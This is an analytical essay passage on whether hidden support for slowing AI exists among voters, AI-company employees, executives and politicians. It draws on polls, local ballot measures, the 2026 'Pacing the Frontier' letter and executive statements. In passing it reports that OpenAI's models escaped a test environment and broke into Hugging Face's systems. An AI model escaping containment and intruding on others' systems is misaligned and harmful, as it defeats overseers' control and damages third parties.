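### Distrust of both parties

In November, voters who wanted to slow AI had no obvious party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally, the Los Angeles Times reported. Even among each party's supporters, roughly three in ten said neither party was better equipped to handle AI. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, wanted regulation and was frustrated with President Trump for opposing it, but she didn't expect Democrats to do better. She said anyone in Washington was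 "weak on doing anything for anyone but themselves right now".

Political scientists distinguish internal efficacy, a person's confidence that she can take part in politics effectively, from external efficacy, her belief that the government will respond. Stewart's complaint is about external efficacy. Pew Research Center asked a more personal question in 2025 and found that most American adults felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives. This kind of control is only loosely related to politics, because a person could gain the right to refuse AI at her doctor's office and still have no influence over how quickly companies train new models.

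These surveys show that many people doubt they have any influence, but not that this doubt keeps them from acting. Distrust can also make people angry enough to organize. Where the local votes took place is better evidence. Ohio ranked fifth among the states in data centers planned or under construction, with more than 200, yet it held about half of the contests. Texas and Virginia, which have the country's two largest data center markets, held none in Ballotpedia's count. Texans opposed local data centers about as often as other Americans did, so a difference in opinion can't explain why Texas had no contests. Residents of Ohio cities can propose changes to the city charter by petition, and Conserve Ohio helped them do it. Texans could vote against data centers only by choosing a candidate.

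A ballot measure also suits people who trust neither party, because they don't have to rely on a politician to keep a promise. Nobody has had a similar chance to vote on the pace of AI development. A city can refuse to rezone land for a data center, but it can't decide how powerful the next model should be. The campaign against data centers may therefore have drawn more people than the small marches for a pause partly because people could vote on data centers, and not only because they cared more about them.

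Britain is only partly comparable with the United States. Support for a pause is at least as high there, and campaigners held several demonstrations against data centers on the same weekend as the London march in February. But residents generally can't force a binding local vote on a planning decision, so opponents have had to rely on protest and lobbying. Pull the Plug wants the government to set up citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would make legally binding decisions about AI. Meanwhile, it has called another march for 5 December (Pull the Plug, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*). If many British supporters are holding back because they think acting won't make a difference, an assembly with real power or a binding local vote should attract far more of them than marches have.

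## People inside AI companies and in politics

Ellen risks her manager's good opinion if she criticizes AI at work. An engineer at an AI company risks more by calling for slower development, because she is criticizing what her employer sells. She is probably paid partly in company shares, which could lose value in a slowdown. Her chief executive answers to investors who paid for fast growth. A member of Congress who agrees with the engineer may lose donors or face attack ads from a network like Leading the Future. Preference falsification is therefore more plausible in these groups than among the public.

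### What it costs to speak

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and anyone who signed could not mention the promise. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, apologized, and the company said it had never taken back anyone's shares. It released most former employees from the promise.

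A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter asking AI companies to stop forbidding criticism about risk. The signatories also wanted protection from retaliation, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, The Hill reported.

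Since January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has forbidden developers of the most advanced models to punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. The law would not protect an engineer who posts online that her company should train models more slowly, and it would not require a rival to hire her. Some of the harshest critics speak out only after they leave. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry in September 2026 and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Zee News' *It can take over the internet*.

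Job candidates can also feel pressure to overstate their concern about safety. Anthropic presents itself as the careful company, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that candidates may name such a practice just to get the job. Other companies would then overestimate how much recruits care about safety.

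### From a taboo to an open letter

A Vox writer recalled later in 2023 that calling for AI to slow down had been "practically taboo" within the tech industry that spring. Talking about the danger was more acceptable. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But Altman also told The Atlantic that people in democracies should cheer on OpenAI's success.

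By June 2026 Anthropic was saying publicly that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" dangerous AI work (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A week later, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier", meaning the most advanced AI. They were mainly worried about AI systems that do AI research.

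The letter asked for the means to slow AI down, but did not ask for a slowdown. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) overstates the request by describing the signers as urging the government to slow AI down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some wanted more than the letter requested. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Dean Ball said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan for it would be negligent.

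Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to the first step. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds advanced models, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, that Altman agreed ninety minutes after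 that, and that Hassabis agreed in the evening.

In November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but asked for laws that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself.

Two powerful executives rejected calls for an industry slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that each company should slow down by itself when safety requires it (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months without asking anyone else to wait. Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, makes most of the chips used to train AI, said in August that companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. By mid-September, he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).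 He also said the country should go "as fast as we can" (The Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*).

### Did they reveal an old view or form a new one?

Most of these men had made their views public earlier, so the nine hours from the first statement to the last are weaker evidence than they seem of one of Kuran's cascades, in which each person who speaks makes it safe for the next. Altman had said in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed the letter, named Hassabis among the leaders who had already supported the ability to slow down. Berkowitz says that Musk had pointedly not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's letter in March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause. His reply in September didn't commit him to much. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic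 CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public.

Amodei says he changed his mind. He wrote that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He attributes his new position to faster progress since about the summer of 2026 and to the attack on Hugging Face. An executive has an obvious motive to prefer this account, since the alternative is admitting that he spent years building something he privately thought should be built more slowly. But his company's record partly supports him. In January he was already warning of "real danger", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and in June Anthropic wanted the option of a pause. By September he wanted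 companies to slow down, and the July attack can explain only this last step.

Employees are a better group in which to look for hidden support, because the only anonymous survey that bears closely on the question was of researchers. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Some of them said which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. About 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress.

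A third of the researchers surveyed wanted AI to go more slowly, in a year when the subject was close to taboo in the industry. This is the best evidence that some insiders held the view before it was respectable. But slightly more respondents wanted to speed up, which counts against a hidden majority. Many respondents worked at universities, and people who choose to work at an AI company may be keener on speed. No one seems to have published anonymous surveys of company staff on this question from just before and just after July 2026. Those would be the obvious way to find out whether the incident changed their minds.

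The signers' comments suggest both changed minds and hidden support. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years at Google measuring what AI can do, called the recent pace "a shock", which suggests he changed his mind. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Employees of Google and OpenAI had used the same idea in an earlier letter about military AI. They claimed that the government was trying to divide the companies, and that this would work only "if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. People who write this way believe their colleagues misjudge one another, though they could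 be wrong.

The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 a few days later, and the total eventually reached 1,386. More than four-fifths of the signers had therefore signed before the public saw any names. Circulating a letter privately helps solve the problem in Kuran's model that no one wants to go first. But if thousands more had been waiting only for others to sign first, the endorsements from Anthropic and OpenAI should have brought them in, and the list grew by just 22% after the launch.

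In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes a rough count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, of who had signed by the first evening.

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The share was highest where the chief executive had signed. This would be expected if employees were afraid to get ahead of their bosses, but Anthropic also recruits people who worry about AI. Signing took little courage at a company that had helped to write the letter. The Meta signatures are more interesting because several of its senior researchers signed, although the company declined to comment and its chief executive later rejected a coordinated slowdown. The 96% who did not sign may have disagreed, been afraid, or not opened the email.

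Some employees probably hid a wish for slower AI development before 2026. Judging by the evidence, the executives more likely changed their position than revealed one they had kept secret.

### A slowdown that costs little

Executives could also have backed a collective slowdown because it suited their companies. Axios sees a prisoner's dilemma in the industry. Suppose two AI companies each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 2 if neither does. If only one slows down, it gets 1 and its rival gets 4. Each company does better by going fast whatever the other does, so both go fast and get 2, even though each would get 3 if both slowed down.

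A chief executive in this position can sincerely call for everyone to slow down while training a bigger model. He isn't falsifying his preference, which is about what all companies should do together. Finding out that his rivals agree with him doesn't help, since he would still gain by going fast, so he needs someone to enforce the deal. If slowing down together were worth 5 rather than 3, he would be willing to slow down as long as he trusted the others to do the same, and then common knowledge could be enough. *Pacing the Frontier* suggests that its signers think they are in the first situation, since it cites competitive pressure and appeals to a government.

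Endorsing a deal that does not exist yet commits a company to little and may even benefit it. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the writer Alberto Romero notes that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier, and a slower race would tend to keep them there. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had also confidentially filed draft paperwork for a public share sale. A reputation for care could appeal to investors. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared both companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that their support for a slowdown was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they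 are supposed to restrain.

Commercial interest could also explain the refusals. Nvidia sells more chips when companies race. Meta was behind, and companies that are catching up have the most to lose from a freeze. Meta again rejected a coordinated slowdown in October, when it released models that Zuckerberg said had reached the frontier (Forlini, 2026, *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*).

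But self-interest doesn't explain everything. Altman said after the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI had paused its own training, and he put off selling shares to the public in 2026 because of the safety work still to do. Those decisions went against OpenAI's commercial interests, though it might have postponed the sale anyway. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, thinks this is only sometimes true. Sacks's dare is a fair test, because keeping to a limit despite losing customers is better evidence of a company's commitment than any statement.

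### What politicians think voters want

Politicians might hide their views on AI, or they might be wrong about what voters think, as studies have shown they are on other issues. In 2012 and 2014 the political scientists David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 state legislators and candidates to estimate opinion in their districts on subjects such as same-sex marriage and background checks for gun buyers. Politicians in both parties thought their constituents were much more conservative than they really were, and Republicans made larger errors. Broockman and Skovron suspected this was because conservative citizens were more likely to contact politicians. In 2019 Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found similar mistakes among senior staff in Congress. The staff who relied most on business and conservative groups for information were the most mistaken.

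Legislators could plausibly make these mistakes about AI, since few voters write to Congress about the pace of AI, while the companies employ lobbyists who visit often. But no published study seems to have asked legislators to guess what their constituents think about it, and by 2026 the polls would have been hard to miss. Polls may not be enough to correct legislators' mistakes, though. When Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 state legislators data on opinion in their own districts, only 11% looked at it, and those who looked were no more accurate afterwards.

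There is also no good evidence that politicians say one thing about AI in public and another in private, but a vote can be a poor guide to a politician's views. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed freeze on state AI laws. Ted Cruz, who had championed the freeze, voted with the majority once it was clear that he would lose, so his vote doesn't show that he opposed it.

In September 2026, less than two months before the election, legislators were asking the Speaker of the House to keep the House in session so they could act on AI. Berkowitz writes that they had suddenly seen they could win political points. That sounds more like the candidates who changed position on data centers than like people admitting a long-held fear. Any Republicans who want a slowdown have a reason to keep quiet, because Trump rejected one. An anonymous survey of members of Congress or their staff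 could help estimate how many there are.

### Insiders and the public

A cascade could happen among insiders without one among the public. An engineer deciding whether to sign a letter looks to her colleagues and her boss. The 1,134 people who signed did so in a summer when the largest American march against fast AI development drew a few hundred people. Public opinion may still have mattered to their employers. Berkowitz suggests that companies publicly put safety first because they feared a crackdown whose terms others would set, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to force a pause.

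The insiders have not set off a cascade among the public so far either. The polls and the San Francisco protests showed no clear surge after the executives spoke in September. This is what one would expect if most people had never hidden their view, because they would not have been afraid to share it even before hearing that Altman agrees with them.

Insiders could still move the public by revealing dangers that outsiders didn't know about. A pact between companies would also show someone like Theusch, the truck driver, that people can control the pace of AI. Ellen would gain less than one might think, because even though the head of Anthropic can now say that AI should slow down, Ellen's manager still wants to hear praise for the new software.
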